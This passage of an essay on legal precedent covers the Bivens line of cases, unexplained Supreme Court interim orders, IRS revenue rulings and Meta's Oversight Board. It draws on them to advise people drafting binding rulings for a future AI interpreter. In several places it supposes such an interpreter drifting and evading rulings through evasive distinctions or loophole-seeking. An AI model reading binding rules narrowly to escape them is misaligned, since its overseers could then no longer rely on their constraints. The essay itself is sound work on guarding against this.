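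The conditions about amendments are less arbitrary than the leash in the airline case, because the Court in *Carlson* rested its decision on the Eighth Amendment. But by 1980 it had allowed suits under three different amendments for much the same reason. If related rulings had to be changed together, as in Mullins's proposed constraint, no single amendment could become a condition, since none is common to all three. The Court instead compared the new claim with one old case at a time. It admitted in *Ziglar* that the differences from *Carlson* were "perhaps small, at least in practical terms", but said that even a modest extension was an extension. It then sent the abuse claim back to the lower courts to consider the special factors.

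The exception for other remedies has a different weakness, because the existence of another remedy was not a new fact. In *Bivens* the government had pointed to a state trespass suit and lost. In *Carlson* the Court went further and said that an alternative would defeat the claim only if Congress had explicitly declared it a substitute and viewed it as equally effective. An interpreter that followed those rulings could not count the mere existence of an alternative against the plaintiff. Yet in *Egbert* the Court said that judges may not second-guess whether a grievance procedure is adequate, even though the innkeeper had no right to take part in it or to appeal to a court.

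*Hernandez* is the easiest of the three to defend because it involved a dispute between two governments, which no earlier case had. Mexico had asked the United States to extradite the agent. Four justices still dissented. Howe (2020), in *Opinion analysis*, quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's view that the setting was familiar and that for the boy's parents it was "Bivens or nothing". Even so, an interpreter could sincerely hold that the 1971 Court had never weighed diplomacy against a damages claim, which gives the case something in common with that of the infected dog.

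The distinction in *Egbert* looks more like an evasion. As Sotomayor pointed out, the plaintiffs in *Egbert* and *Bivens* were both US citizens who said that rank-and-file federal officers had entered their property without a warrant and used excessive force. She thought the only arguable difference was which agency employed the officers. If that counted, no case could ever match *Bivens* again, because the Federal Bureau of Narcotics no longer exists. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wanted to end *Bivens* claims altogether, also struggled to see a meaningful difference. A distinction is probably evasive when a judge who likes the precedent and a judge who wants to get rid of it agree that the new facts match. The majority answered that the agent was enforcing immigration law near a border, where liability could affect national security.

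The majority was much stricter with the appeals court, which had tried to distinguish *Hernandez* on the grounds that the agent was not at the border itself, the guest had come from New York, and everything had happened on American soil. The Supreme Court called these distinctions irrelevant and said the appeals court had analysed the case at "too granular a level". It thus read its refusal in *Hernandez* broadly, as covering border security in general, and its approval in *Bivens* narrowly. People checking an AI interpreter for drift could look for the same pattern by testing whether it accepts smaller differences as reasons to distinguish a ruling it disfavours than one it favours.

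By 2025 the Court had almost stopped explaining why a context was new. In the Supreme Court's *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), a federal prisoner alleged that officers had physically abused him in solitary confinement. *Carlson* had also involved a federal prisoner, federal officers and the Eighth Amendment, though the claim there was medical neglect. The Court simply asserted that the case arose in a new context and listed special factors: Congress had legislated on prisoners' suits without creating this kind of claim, such claims could make prisons harder to run, and prisoners had other remedies. According to SCOTUSblog, the prisoner had tried to use the grievance system, but the officers refused to give him the forms. The Court issued an unsigned opinion without hearing oral argument, and SCOTUSblog's *Goldey v. Fields* (2025) lists the vote as 9–0.

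### What the 1971 opinion could have said

The phrase "special factors counselling hesitation" did the most to weaken Bivens. The Supreme Court used it in 1971 to say that nothing unusual stood in the way of Bivens's claim, but did not define it. In *Ziglar* the Court noted that it had never defined the phrase and inferred that a special factor is anything that makes a court hesitate to say that judges are well suited to weigh the costs and benefits of a damages claim. A drafter who writes "unless special circumstances apply" into a reference ruling likewise lets the interpreter define the exception.

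A scope clause would have helped a little. The Court could have said that its decision covered all federal officers who search or arrest people in the United States, whatever their agency. The agent in *Egbert* would plainly have been covered, and the border exception would have contradicted the text of the ruling. But later majorities showed little respect for the text of these rulings. *Carlson*'s rule on alternative remedies was a kind of scope clause, and the Court dropped it. When the innkeeper relied on *Davis*, the majority replied that the case "carries little weight" because the Court's approach had changed since. The Court kept the results of the old cases but discarded their tests. In *Ziglar*, it said it did not mean to cast doubt on *Bivens* in search-and-seizure cases, yet five years later it rejected the innkeeper's search-and-seizure claim.

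The Court could have excluded conditions about an officer's rank or agency by listing the material facts in its 1971 opinion. The appeals court in *Ziglar* used something like a list of two facts, the right and the kind of injury, and the Supreme Court overrode it. A list in the 1971 opinion would have carried more authority, but it still wouldn't have stopped the exceptions, which make up eight of the eleven rows in the table.

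Resolved variants would have been the best defence against those distinctions. Suppose the 1971 Court had also ruled for a man beaten at his home near the border by immigration officers whose agency had its own complaints procedure. Neither of the majority's grounds in *Egbert* would then have been new, and the Court would have had to follow the variant or reject it openly. But no variant written in 1971 could have included a statute from 1995, and hardly anyone would have thought to include a detention policy like the one after September 11. Variants can also be too broad. One that covered every shooting by a border agent would have forced courts to allow damages in *Hernandez*, regardless of the effect on relations with Mexico.

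The justices could not have made much use of this device. US federal courts decide only actual cases and controversies, so later judges could have ignored an invented variant as a passing remark. Founders can rule on invented variants because they are not limited to actual cases.

Tighter drafting could not have saved *Bivens* from a Court determined to end it, because the Court could have overruled it at any time. In *Egbert*, the majority said that it would not imply such claims if *Bivens* came up today, but that it did not need to reconsider the case. At most, tighter drafting could have forced the Court to choose between following *Bivens* and openly overruling it. An AI interpreter with no power to overrule could lawfully only follow the ruling. The history also suggests that a ban on overruling is not the main cause of narrowing, since the Court was free to overrule *Bivens* and still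 preferred to narrow it for forty years.

### Whether the narrowing was legitimate

The Court's defence is that *Bivens* was a mistake about the separation of powers. Deciding who may sue federal officials for money means weighing legal costs, burdens on officials and effects on the whole government, which is a job for Congress as the lawmaker. In *Hernandez* the Court added that lawmakers do not pursue any law's purpose without limit. They may want to create a right without allowing private damages suits to enforce it, and a court that adds such suits may upset their compromise. When the Court decided *Bivens*, it routinely read damages claims into statutes that did not mention them, but it later gave up that practice. On this view the three old cases remain from that period, and the Court keeps them because the law is settled and people rely on it.

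This is a serious argument, but it is an argument against *Bivens* itself, because Congress had not authorised that suit in 1971 either. Gorsuch recognised that if the question is whether a court is better equipped than Congress to weigh the costs and benefits, the answer will always be no. He thought the Court should say so and stop giving future plaintiffs "false hope". Sotomayor made a similar criticism while defending the remedy. She wrote that the majority had contravened *Bivens* without overruling it, and would deny a remedy to people whose situations were materially the same.

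In a 2010 article about the warnings that police must give suspects, the law professor Barry Friedman called this kind of thing "stealth overruling". He objects that a court which guts a precedent without saying so hides the change from the public, who can't argue about a decision they don't know about. This objection is stronger for an AI interpreter, since reference rulings are meant to make changes visible.

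Richard Re, whom Mullins cites, is more forgiving of narrow readings, as long as the precedent is ambiguous enough to make them reasonable. *Hernandez* probably meets that standard, because it was unclear what "special factors" meant. *Egbert* is harder to defend, since the 1971 holding referred to any federal agent. Under Re's standard, each unclear phrase a drafter leaves in a ruling gives the interpreter a legitimate reason to read the ruling narrowly.

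In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (2026), Capps argues that respecting a precedent requires a judge to treat its holding as true for the purposes of the case and adjust her other beliefs to fit. Using *Bivens* as his example, he imagines a trial judge in 1971 hearing a claim under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. Before *Bivens*, she gives a 10% chance that both the Third and Fourth Amendments allow damages claims, 5% that only the Fourth does, 5% that only the Third does, and 80% that neither does. The Third Amendment claim therefore has a 15% chance of being valid. After *Bivens*, she must rule out every possibility in which the Fourth Amendment allows no claim. That leaves both amendments allowing claims, or only the Fourth, and she scales these probabilities up from 10% and 5% to about 67% and 33%. The Third Amendment claim is now more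 likely valid than not, so she should let it proceed.

On Capps's theory, a ruling can reach well beyond its own facts, which is close to the opposite of what happened to *Bivens*. But *Egbert* is not automatically wrong under that theory, because by 2022 a judge also had to treat as correct eleven refusals to extend *Bivens*, which weigh against extending it again. Her belief that *Bivens* was wrong, however, would not justify keeping it narrow.

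The result also depends on the judge's starting beliefs. If she had given only a 2% chance to damages claims under both amendments and 13% to the Fourth alone, the same calculation would give the Third Amendment claim about a 13% chance, and she would dismiss it in good faith. Capps accepts that judges with different starting beliefs can disagree. But an AI interpreter whose beliefs had drifted could follow his method exactly and still narrow every ruling it received. In the original example, the judge changed her mind about the Third Amendment because she thought the least implausible explanation for a damages claim under one amendment applied to all of the first eight. Founders who want a reference ruling to apply that broadly would have to write the explanation into it.

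## Rulings without reasons: the Supreme Court's interim orders

The Supreme Court explained in 1971 why Bivens could sue, although later majorities set that explanation aside. It now explains many of its interim orders in a few sentences or not at all. An interim order decides what happens while a lawsuit is still going on. Typically a district court blocks a government policy, and the government appeals and asks the Supreme Court for a stay, which suspends the district court's order in the meantime. The justices rarely hear argument on these requests and often don't reveal how they voted. In the term that ended in 2025 they made more substantive decisions this way than in argued cases, according to ProPublica's *The New Supreme Court*.

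The Court also expects lower courts to follow these orders in later cases. When an order comes without reasons, a judge still has to work out which other cases it binds.

### Binding in "like cases"

In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let President Trump fire members of two independent agencies, including the National Labor Relations Board, although Congress had allowed removal only for good cause. Trump had also fired the Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and a district court ruled for them. In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Supreme Court stayed that ruling, and the majority wrote that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It explained that interim orders do not settle the underlying legal question, but they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". So a judge deciding whether to pause a policy should weigh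 the harms as the Supreme Court weighed them in a similar case.

The word "like" is hard to apply because the majority did not say what makes a difference between cases "pertinent". It named one similarity, that the safety commission exercises executive power much as the labour board does, and found no pertinent difference. But some differences between agencies must count, because the majority had already made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Wilcox*.

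Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wrote that *Wilcox* contained one sentence hinting at the legal question and two on the balance of harms. The majority cited that order as its only basis for a second stay, which she called "layering nothing on nothing". She also thought the two stays had all but overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld protections against removal at such agencies. A drafter should worry about this because an AI interpreter that may not overrule a reference ruling could still weaken it through quick provisional decisions, if those decisions also bind.

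The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, shows why an unexplained order is hard to apply. Suppose two groups challenge similar funding cuts, and the Court stays a ruling for the first group. The second group may still win if the Court issued the stay because the first had no right to sue, but it will probably lose if the Court thought the cut was lawful. Without an explanation, the next judge can't tell which reason the Court had. By late July 2025, Vladeck had counted seven orders since early May that granted the Trump administration relief with no explanation.

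### The charge of defiance

In August 2025, five Supreme Court justices stayed a ruling that had restored cancelled research grants (*National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, 2025). Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, criticised lower courts, writing that judges may disagree with the Supreme Court's decisions but "they are never free to defy them". By his count, the Court had recently had to step in three times in cases that its precedents already settled.

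The precedent in the grants case was *Department of Education v. California*, an interim order with a short opinion saying that claims to enforce a contractual duty to pay belong in a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. Gorsuch argued that this reasoning binds lower courts even though the order was provisional. He fairly complained that the district judge had cited the *California* dissents as persuasive authority. But Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for four justices, distinguished *California* too, because the judge in the grants case had also struck down the general directives behind the cancellations. Outsiders can follow the dispute over whether a challenge to a policy is really a claim on a contract, and take a side, because the Court had given a reason in *California*.

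Another of Gorsuch's examples was *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, a case about deporting people to countries other than their own. The Court had stayed a district judge's order of 18 April without explanation. The judge concluded that his later order still stood, because the Court had not mentioned it and a dissent suggested it was not before the Court. The justices then clarified that their stay covered the later order too. Gorsuch treated the judge's conclusion as defiance. Vladeck, in *174. Justice Gorsuch's Attack on Lower Courts*, calls that accusation "risible", because the majority could easily have said what it meant.

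### Two stays in one dispute

A dispute about Venezuelan migrants shows the problem more clearly. Temporary protected status lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. In early 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem cancelled an extension of this status for Venezuelans and then ended the status itself. A district court in California suspended both decisions as a preliminary measure, and in May the Supreme Court stayed the suspension. The Court left open one kind of challenge, about work permits and other papers valid until October 2026. The order's text, reproduced under the Ninth Circuit's *National TPS Alliance v. Noem*, gives no reason for the stay.

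In September the district court entered final judgment against the government. The government again asked for a stay, but the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, refused. It rejected the argument that the May order controlled the new request (Atkins, 2025, *9th Circ. Won't Stay Venezuelans' TPS Win Amid Feds' Appeal*). The government then argued to the Supreme Court in its *Noem v. NTPSA II Stay Application* (2025) that the new judgment rested on the same flawed grounds as the order the Court had already stayed.

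One obvious difference was that the May stay concerned a preliminary order, while the September request concerned a final judgment. Whether that difference mattered depends on why the Court granted the May stay. The table lists four possible reasons. The government had argued the first, and the other three are guesses of the kind a lower court would have to make.

| Possible reason for the May stay | Does a final judgment matter? | Relying on the difference would be |
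|---|---|---|
| Congress barred courts from reviewing these decisions | No, the bar applies at every stage | evasive |
| The government would suffer more harm than the migrants | Only if the harms have changed | evasive, unless there is new evidence of harm |
| The district court had too little evidence before it | Yes, if the evidence is now complete | honest |
| The relief was too broad for a preliminary order | Possibly, since a final judgment can justify broader relief | probably honest |

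Someone who assumed the first reason would think judges were disobeying the Supreme Court, while someone who assumed the third would think they were doing their job. Rereading the May order would not settle their disagreement, because the order is consistent with all four reasons.

In October 2025, the Supreme Court granted the second stay in *Noem v. National TPS Alliance*. The majority wrote that the stage of the case had changed but that the legal arguments and relative harms "generally have not". This ruled out a distinction based on the stage of the case, much as a resolved variant would. The majority still didn't say which of the government's arguments had persuaded it.

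The gap mattered again in February 2026, when the Ninth Circuit considered the same status for people from Nepal, Honduras and Nicaragua. The government was meanwhile telling the Supreme Court, in its application in *Doe v. Noem* (2026), that both Venezuelan orders reflected its likely success on the law, including the bar on judicial review. The Ninth Circuit panel said the orders "contained no reasoning" and so did not inform its view of the legal issues, according to The Federalist's *9th Circuit Rules DHS Can Ax Temporary Protected Status* (2026). It ruled for the government on its own analysis. The panel had no obvious motive to play down orders that favoured the side it agreed with, so its comment is fairly good evidence that the orders were unclear and that the judges were not just being stubborn.

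### More opinions in 2026

During 2026 the Court began to explain its interim orders more often. Vladeck (2026), in *253. Introducing "The Court We Need"*, counts the emergency requests that the Court granted without oral argument. In the term that began in October 2024, the Court granted 28 and wrote a majority opinion for three. In the following term it had granted 19 by late September 2026, eight of them with an opinion. All eight were among the nine requests granted after the middle of May. Some of the grants without an opinion, such as *Boyle*, gave a little reasoning, so the number with no explanation at all is smaller.

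Days after that count, the Court let the government resume deportations in *D.V.D.*, again without explanation, though it also agreed to hear the case in full. In *254. Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About "D.V.D. III"*, Vladeck sees this as a retreat from the Court's apparent new norm of explaining its orders in writing.

When a court gives no reasons, people try to infer them from who wins. Bannon (2026), in *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump*, found that the Court had sided with the administration in 80 per cent of its emergency rulings. In the grants case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said she could see only two rules, that there are no fixed rules and that this administration always wins. A high success rate doesn't prove her right, since the government may choose to bring its stronger cases. But the suspicion of favouritism is hard to answer in cases where the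 Court has given no reasons.

The one grant without an opinion between mid-May and late September quickly caused trouble. On 10 September, in *No. 26A326* (2026), the Supreme Court used standard wording to stay a temporary order about Missouri's congressional map, so Missouri would vote in November under its 2022 map, not the one its legislature had drawn in 2025 to help Republicans. Eleven days later another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, called for a permanent injunction that would have required the 2025 map. The Supreme Court blocked that too, this time with a written opinion and no noted dissents. The Court wrote that its view "should come as no surprise", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Finally Puts an End to Missouri Republicans' Map Scheme* (2026).

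Vladeck had defended the lower courts in 2025, but he thinks those in the Missouri case deserved the rebuke. He adds that unexplained orders give judges more room for such attempts. Yet the Eighth Circuit's step resembled the Ninth Circuit's. In both disputes the Supreme Court had stayed a temporary order, and a lower court then backed a permanent one. The two are hard to tell apart without guessing why the Court granted the stays. In Missouri the reason was easy to guess. The election was weeks away, the state needed one settled map, and a second change would cause the same disruption at any stage of the case. Critics could call the Eighth Circuit's decision evasive because the circumstances made the purpose of the stay plain. Founders can't count on that, since readers a century later may no longer know the circumstances.

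Declaring a ruling binding doesn't help much either. In July 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Texas, granted the administration's request for a "precedential stay" of three rulings on detaining migrants without a bond hearing. Vladeck describes the order as unsigned and unexplained. A senior Justice Department official celebrated it as confirming the government's position on the Constitution. The legal commentary site Balls and Strikes reports that two days after the order, a judge in Laredo nevertheless held such detention unconstitutional, observing that the stay was "issued without analysis". She knew the stay was meant to be a precedent, but not which legal point it established.

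### What a stated reason adds and costs

Frederick Schauer argues in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. The ruling "The airline must carry this dog" concerns one dog, but the reason "Refusing to carry what a disabled passenger needs in order to travel amounts to refusing the passenger" also covers a wheelchair and an oxygen cylinder. A tribunal that gives this reason commits itself, at least provisionally, to the same outcome in those cases. A decision-maker who wants to keep her options open may therefore prefer to give no reason.

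A reason can also make an honest distinction easier to recognise. In August 2026 the Supreme Court stayed an injunction against a presidential order on voting by mail. It held that the challenge had come too early because the agencies had not yet issued final regulations, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026). ProPublica reports that three weeks later the Court stopped the Postal Service from imposing its new regulations on voting by mail. The August ruling rested on timing, so a later ruling against the regulations did not have to contradict it. Without that reason, the two results would look inconsistent, and a lower court could easily have taken the August stay as approval of the policy.

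The grants case shows the risk of hasty reasoning. Jackson pointed out that the Court had spent nine days on *California*, without full briefing or argument, and that half a paragraph of its reasoning was now helping to decide the fate of hundreds of millions of dollars for medical research. Founders could make the same mistake on a longer timescale. Their reason about the dog also applies to the oxygen cylinder, which could be a fire hazard, whether or not anyone thought about cylinders when they wrote it.

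In his defence of judicial minimalism, set out most fully in *One Case at a Time* (1999), Cass Sunstein argues for limiting this kind of commitment. He thinks courts should often decide the case in front of them and say no more than they need to justify the result. When judges know little about how a field will develop, ruling narrowly leads to fewer and smaller mistakes and leaves legislatures and later courts free to learn. A modest reason also lets people agree on a result when they disagree about the theory behind it. Sunstein accepts that broad rulings are sometimes better, for instance when people need a clear rule to plan around.

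This argument applies especially strongly to founders writing for centuries ahead, because they know very little about the disputes to come. It doesn't support leaving out the reason, though, because even a minimalist court gives some justification. A minimalist court also leaves open questions to legislatures and later judges whom it broadly trusts, while the founders would be leaving them to the AI interpreter whose drift they want to catch.

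A reasonable compromise is to give a reason and limit its reach. The tribunal could say that refusing the dog was discrimination because the passenger cannot travel without it and it endangers nobody on board. That reason covers the dog with the sore paw but leaves undecided the cases of the infected dog and, if it could catch fire, the oxygen cylinder. "Endangers" still needs some explanation, or the interpreter could stretch it as the Court stretched "special factors" in the *Bivens* cases.

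If the founders had recorded only that the airline discriminated against this passenger, the people checking the interpreter for drift could still list every difference between her case and a later one, including a dog's sore paw. But to decide whether the paw mattered, they would have to guess what the ruling was for, and the interpreter could offer a different guess that fits the outcome equally well. If they have the reason, they can ask whether the sore paw means the passenger can travel without her dog, and whether it endangers anyone. Both answers are no, so the distinction is evasive. The October 2025 order ruled out one difference between two cases but gave the next panel no guidance on the others, so the founders should attach a reason to each resolved variant as well as to the main ruling.

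## Rulings limited to stated facts: US revenue rulings and Meta's Oversight Board

Even when a ruling gives its reason, an interpreter can claim that the reason holds only for leashed dogs. Founders can respond by listing in the ruling the facts that mattered, called its designated material facts. The idea comes from Arthur Goodhart's 1930 theory of precedent. The US Internal Revenue Service and Meta's Oversight Board both limit their rulings to stated facts.

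### Goodhart's method

Goodhart distrusted the rules that judges announce, because judges often state them too broadly or too narrowly and later courts correct them by pointing to the facts. He therefore looked for the binding part of a case in its facts. Lücke's *Ratio Decidendi* (1989) quotes his summary of the method, which is to find "the facts treated by the judge as material" and then the decision the judge based on them.

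One of Goodhart's examples was *Hambrook v Stokes*, an English case from the 1920s. The defendant's carelessness caused a road accident that threatened a child, and the child's mother died of shock after seeing it. Her husband won damages. Goodhart thought the estate of a bystander who didn't know the child could also recover, but only if the judge had treated the family relationship as immaterial.

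He also had default rules for facts that a judge did not classify. The date of the events is immaterial unless the judge says otherwise, which is why an old case can govern a new one. But if a court gives no opinion, every fact in the record counts as material unless plainly irrelevant, so the precedent is narrow. Under this default, a reference ruling that recorded only the facts and the result might well include the leash among its conditions.

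The legal theorist Julius Stone objected that the material facts don't settle which later cases a precedent governs, because each fact can be described more or less generally. Samek (1964) sets out and endorses this objection in *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi*. In the airline ruling, the refusing party could be described as an airline, a carrier or any business, and the dog as a dog, an animal or an aid. The passenger could be described as unable to travel without it, unable to travel alone without it, or just finding travel harder without it. An interpreter that accepts these three facts as material has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules to choose from. Stone added that if a precedent binds only when the new facts match the old ones in every respect, it binds in almost no cases.

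### What counts as a material fact

Lücke thinks Goodhart's theory is the best account of precedent anyone has proposed, but that its two key words are ambiguous.

"Facts" can mean particular events or classes of events. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had found a dead snail in her ginger beer. The particular fact is the snail in her drink, while the class could be harmful drinks, harmful things for human consumption, or anything capable of causing harm. A rule needs classes, and the choice of class determines how many later cases the rule covers. Lücke prefers to keep the particular facts and compare cases by analogy. On his view, a precedent binds a lower court only when the new case is factually similar and at least as strong, which is close to the result model. If a mother's claim is stronger than a bystander's, a decision for the bystander binds a court to find for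 the mother, but not the reverse.

Calling a fact "material" can mean that it is important for justifying this decision or that it is important for a rule about future cases. *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867) shows the difference. An employee had committed fraud to benefit his employer, and the judge stated a rule that made employers liable for frauds committed "for his master's benefit". In 1912 the House of Lords held another employer liable although the employee had acted for his own benefit. The benefit to the employer had strengthened the case for liability in 1867, but the later rule did not require it.

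The leash, too, made the airline's refusal harder to defend, so a careful tribunal asked to list every fact that helped the passenger would include it. Founders should list a fact only if the passenger would have lost without it.

Lücke would not give a judge this much control, because a judge who declared the mother's relationship immaterial would be making law for cases not before the court. That limit does not apply to founders, so they can say that their ruling does not depend on the leash.

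### "Enough" and "only"

A list of facts can be read as exhaustive or as open to extension. Lücke gives the example of a statute that awards damages to "parents and other close blood relations". Readers could fairly infer that it excludes other bystanders, but he says they should never draw that inference from the same words in a judgment, because later courts may extend a precedent to weaker cases. A reference ruling is a decided case, but the founders issue it as binding text, so an interpreter could plausibly read its list as it would a statute's. The founders therefore need to say whether the list is exhaustive.

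Suppose the airline ruling lists four facts: an airline refused to carry a dog, the passenger is disabled, she cannot travel without the dog, and the dog endangers nobody on board. The founders could add either "These facts are enough for this outcome" or "This ruling applies only to these facts." The first version protects the ruling better, although the second looks more careful.

If the four facts are enough, nothing else in the record was necessary, so an interpreter that requires a leash contradicts the ruling. "Only" makes the four facts necessary but not sufficient, so an interpreter can add the leash as a fifth condition without contradicting the ruling. "Only" also stops the ruling from applying to railways, even if the interpreter can see that the reason applies to them equally well.

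| Later case | "These facts are enough" | "Applies only to these facts" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained assistance dog, off the leash | covered; a leash condition contradicts the ruling | the interpreter may add a leash condition |
| Railway refuses the same dog | left open; the interpreter may extend the ruling | not covered |
| Dog with a sore paw | covered, but the interpreter may claim an exception | the interpreter may claim an exception |
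| Dog with a dangerous infection | not covered, because it endangers people | not covered |

Neither wording reliably stops the sore-paw exception. Because the tribunal decided a case about a healthy dog, an interpreter can reasonably read "enough" as "enough when nothing else is going on". That reading allows the exception even though the dog with the sore paw fits all four facts. The founders could rule it out by writing "enough, whatever else is true", but that would be another flat ban on exceptions. On an evacuation flight, the airline would have to carry a dog that endangers nobody on board, even if the dog took the last space and a person was left behind.

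### Revenue rulings

For decades, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published revenue rulings, which are its official interpretations of how tax law applies to stated facts. A ruling usually has headings for the issue, the facts, the law and analysis, and the holding.

In Revenue Ruling 2002-19, the IRS considered whether people could deduct the cost of a weight-loss programme as a medical expense. In the stated facts, a doctor had diagnosed taxpayer A as obese, and A had no other disease. Taxpayer B was not obese but had high blood pressure, and a doctor had told B to lose weight to treat it. Both paid a joining fee and further fees for regular meetings, bought the programme's own low-calorie food, and were not reimbursed. US law allows a deduction for treating a disease but not for spending that merely benefits general health. The IRS held that A and B could count the fees as medical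 expenses but not the food, since it replaced food they would have eaten anyway.

Using two taxpayers is good drafting. B's win shows that the taxpayer need not be obese, and A's shows that the taxpayer need not have high blood pressure. But both attended meetings, so the listed facts don't show whether a later taxpayer with the same diagnosis would also win after using a phone app that has no meetings.

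Under Treasury regulations, taxpayers may generally rely on these rulings, but each ruling applies the law to the entire set of facts involved. The regulations caution taxpayers and officials against reaching the same conclusion in other cases "unless the facts and circumstances are substantially the same". This is an "only" clause, softened by "substantially". The regulations give no test for which differences are substantial, so readers have to get one from the ruling's analysis. In the app case the analysis gives a fairly clear answer, because the fees were deductible as payment for treating a disease.

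The IRS has good reason to be cautious, because people arrange their affairs to fit favourable rulings, and a tax adviser could stretch a generous one to cover a scheme the IRS never considered. Founders worried about an AI interpreter expect the opposite problem, that it will read their rulings too narrowly.

In *Walker v. Commissioner* (1993), a taxpayer and the IRS disagreed about whether his facts matched a revenue ruling. Commuting costs generally aren't deductible, but Revenue Ruling 90-23 allowed taxpayers with a "regular place of business" to deduct daily travel between home and a temporary work site. Charles Walker, a self-employed logger, cut timber at changing sites in the Black Hills National Forest and did some of his work at home. The Tax Court held that his home was a regular place of business, so the ruling covered his trips to the forest.

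The IRS announced in 1994 that it would not follow the decision. Revenue Ruling 99-7, which restates its position, gives this deduction to taxpayers who have a regular work location "away from the taxpayer's residence". Those words add a condition that Walker did not meet. A separate rule covers people whose home is their principal place of business.

The condition isn't obviously evasive, because if an hour of sharpening saws in the garage made a home a place of business, many people could turn an ordinary commute into a deductible trip. But Walker had a fair complaint, because his situation fit the ordinary meaning of the published phrase. As Stone would have predicted, the dispute was about how broadly to read one listed fact. Defining "regular place of business" in 1990 would probably have prevented it.

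The IRS may also revise its rulings openly, but the Tax Court has been willing to hold it to them until it does. In *Rauenhorst v. Commissioner* (2002), the court refused to let the agency's lawyers argue against a ruling that was still in force. An AI interpreter could add the words "away from the taxpayer's residence" to a reference ruling only by claiming that they had been there all along.

### Meta's Oversight Board

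Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board's decision on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Other users may have posted the same picture, so the Board's founding documents also have to define how widely each decision applies.

The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) extends a decision to "identical content with parallel context". If Meta finds such content, it must analyse whether applying the decision to it is technically and operationally feasible. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta has seven days to act on the post itself. Meta must also look for identical content in a parallel context, and act promptly if it decides that it has the capacity. The bylaws' long list of definitions does not include this phrase.

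Meta supplied its own definition when the first decisions came out. *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (Bickert, 2021) gives the example of an image that the Board has ordered Meta to remove. Meta may also remove another person's post that shares the image with the same sentiment, but a post that condemns the image stays up because its context is not parallel. Meta's policy staff read the Board's decision to work out what counts as identical and which contexts are parallel, and its operations staff then work out how to enforce the result.

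"Identical" is a demanding test, but it is hard to manipulate because two copies of a photograph either match or they don't. Meta does warn, on a later page about the process, that its systems can miss posts that are similar but not similar enough. "Parallel context" is much easier to manipulate. Meta can reasonably use it to distinguish people who support an image from people who condemn it, but the phrase could also cover the country, the date, the size of the audience or the poster's past behaviour. Meta decides which of these count, although the Board's decision is supposed to constrain Meta. An AI interpreter would have the same discretion if a reference ruling covered "identical refusals in a parallel context".

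Under the plan in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the Board could ask for a decision to apply to other copies of the same content, and the company would comply where feasible. The 2023 charter does not list this among the Board's powers.

A post that raises the same question with a different picture falls outside the rule. Bickert calls this "similar content" and says the Board can influence it through policy recommendations, which Meta must consider but need not accept. The bylaws add only that decisions will inform Meta when it refines its policies in similar contexts. If the airline ruling worked this way, it would cover a second refusal of the same dog, while a refusal of another passenger's dog would lead to a recommendation.

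The Board itself works under a looser standard. Under the charter, it should treat its earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" in a new case if the facts, the policies "or other factors" are substantially similar. A precedent can therefore influence cases well beyond identical posts, but a later panel may still depart from it. The Board's decisions are binding in only a very narrow range of cases, though they are persuasive in a much wider one. A reference ruling has to bind across that wider range, so founders can't copy either the binding rule or the persuasive one.

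It is difficult to tell how many other posts the decisions have affected. In January 2021 Bickert said that Meta could not yet give a number. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) summarises Meta's progress by counting the 326 recommendations it had responded to by the end of 2025, but the summary has no count of identical posts. Without that count, outsiders can't easily check whether Meta reads "parallel context" generously or narrowly.

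In one case, Meta added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that its systems removed automatically. Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and the Oversight Board reports that 210 of those appeals succeeded. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board selected the case. Exact matching spread Meta's own mistake here, but it would spread a mistaken Board ruling just as efficiently.

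*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the Board's decisions have force only to the extent that Meta agrees they do, and only for as long as it agrees. Meta could refuse to follow a decision it disliked, so its good behaviour under a vague phrase is weak evidence of how an interpreter without that option would behave. Such an interpreter may look harder for loopholes.

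### What a list of facts costs

The drafter has to choose how general to make each listed fact. If she writes "airline", a ferry company can refuse the dog until the interpreter agrees to extend the ruling. If she writes "business", the ruling might force a factory to let the dog into a sterile laboratory, where it endangers nobody but ruins the product. The stated reason helps her choose. The passenger won because refusing her dog stopped her from travelling. That reason applies to any passenger carrier but has little to do with laboratories, so "passenger carrier" is about as general as the reason supports.

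A fact's significance can also change after the founders have listed it, as happened in the weight-loss rulings when medical knowledge changed. In 1979 the IRS refused a deduction to someone who had joined a programme for general health and appearance, not to treat a disease. By 2002 it could cite medical authorities who regarded obesity as a disease in its own right, and it allowed A's deduction on that basis. A 1979 list that declared a taxpayer's weight permanently irrelevant would have prevented the IRS from allowing that deduction.

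In the airline case, the fact most likely to become outdated is that the passenger cannot travel without the dog. Suppose robot guides become common, and a blind passenger could manage with one but has relied on her dog for years. She no longer fits the list, so under the "only" wording the ruling can't apply to her. Under the "enough" wording, the ruling doesn't settle her case, but the interpreter may still extend it to her. "Enough" works better here when circumstances change, though an interpreter that has drifted could decline to extend the ruling.

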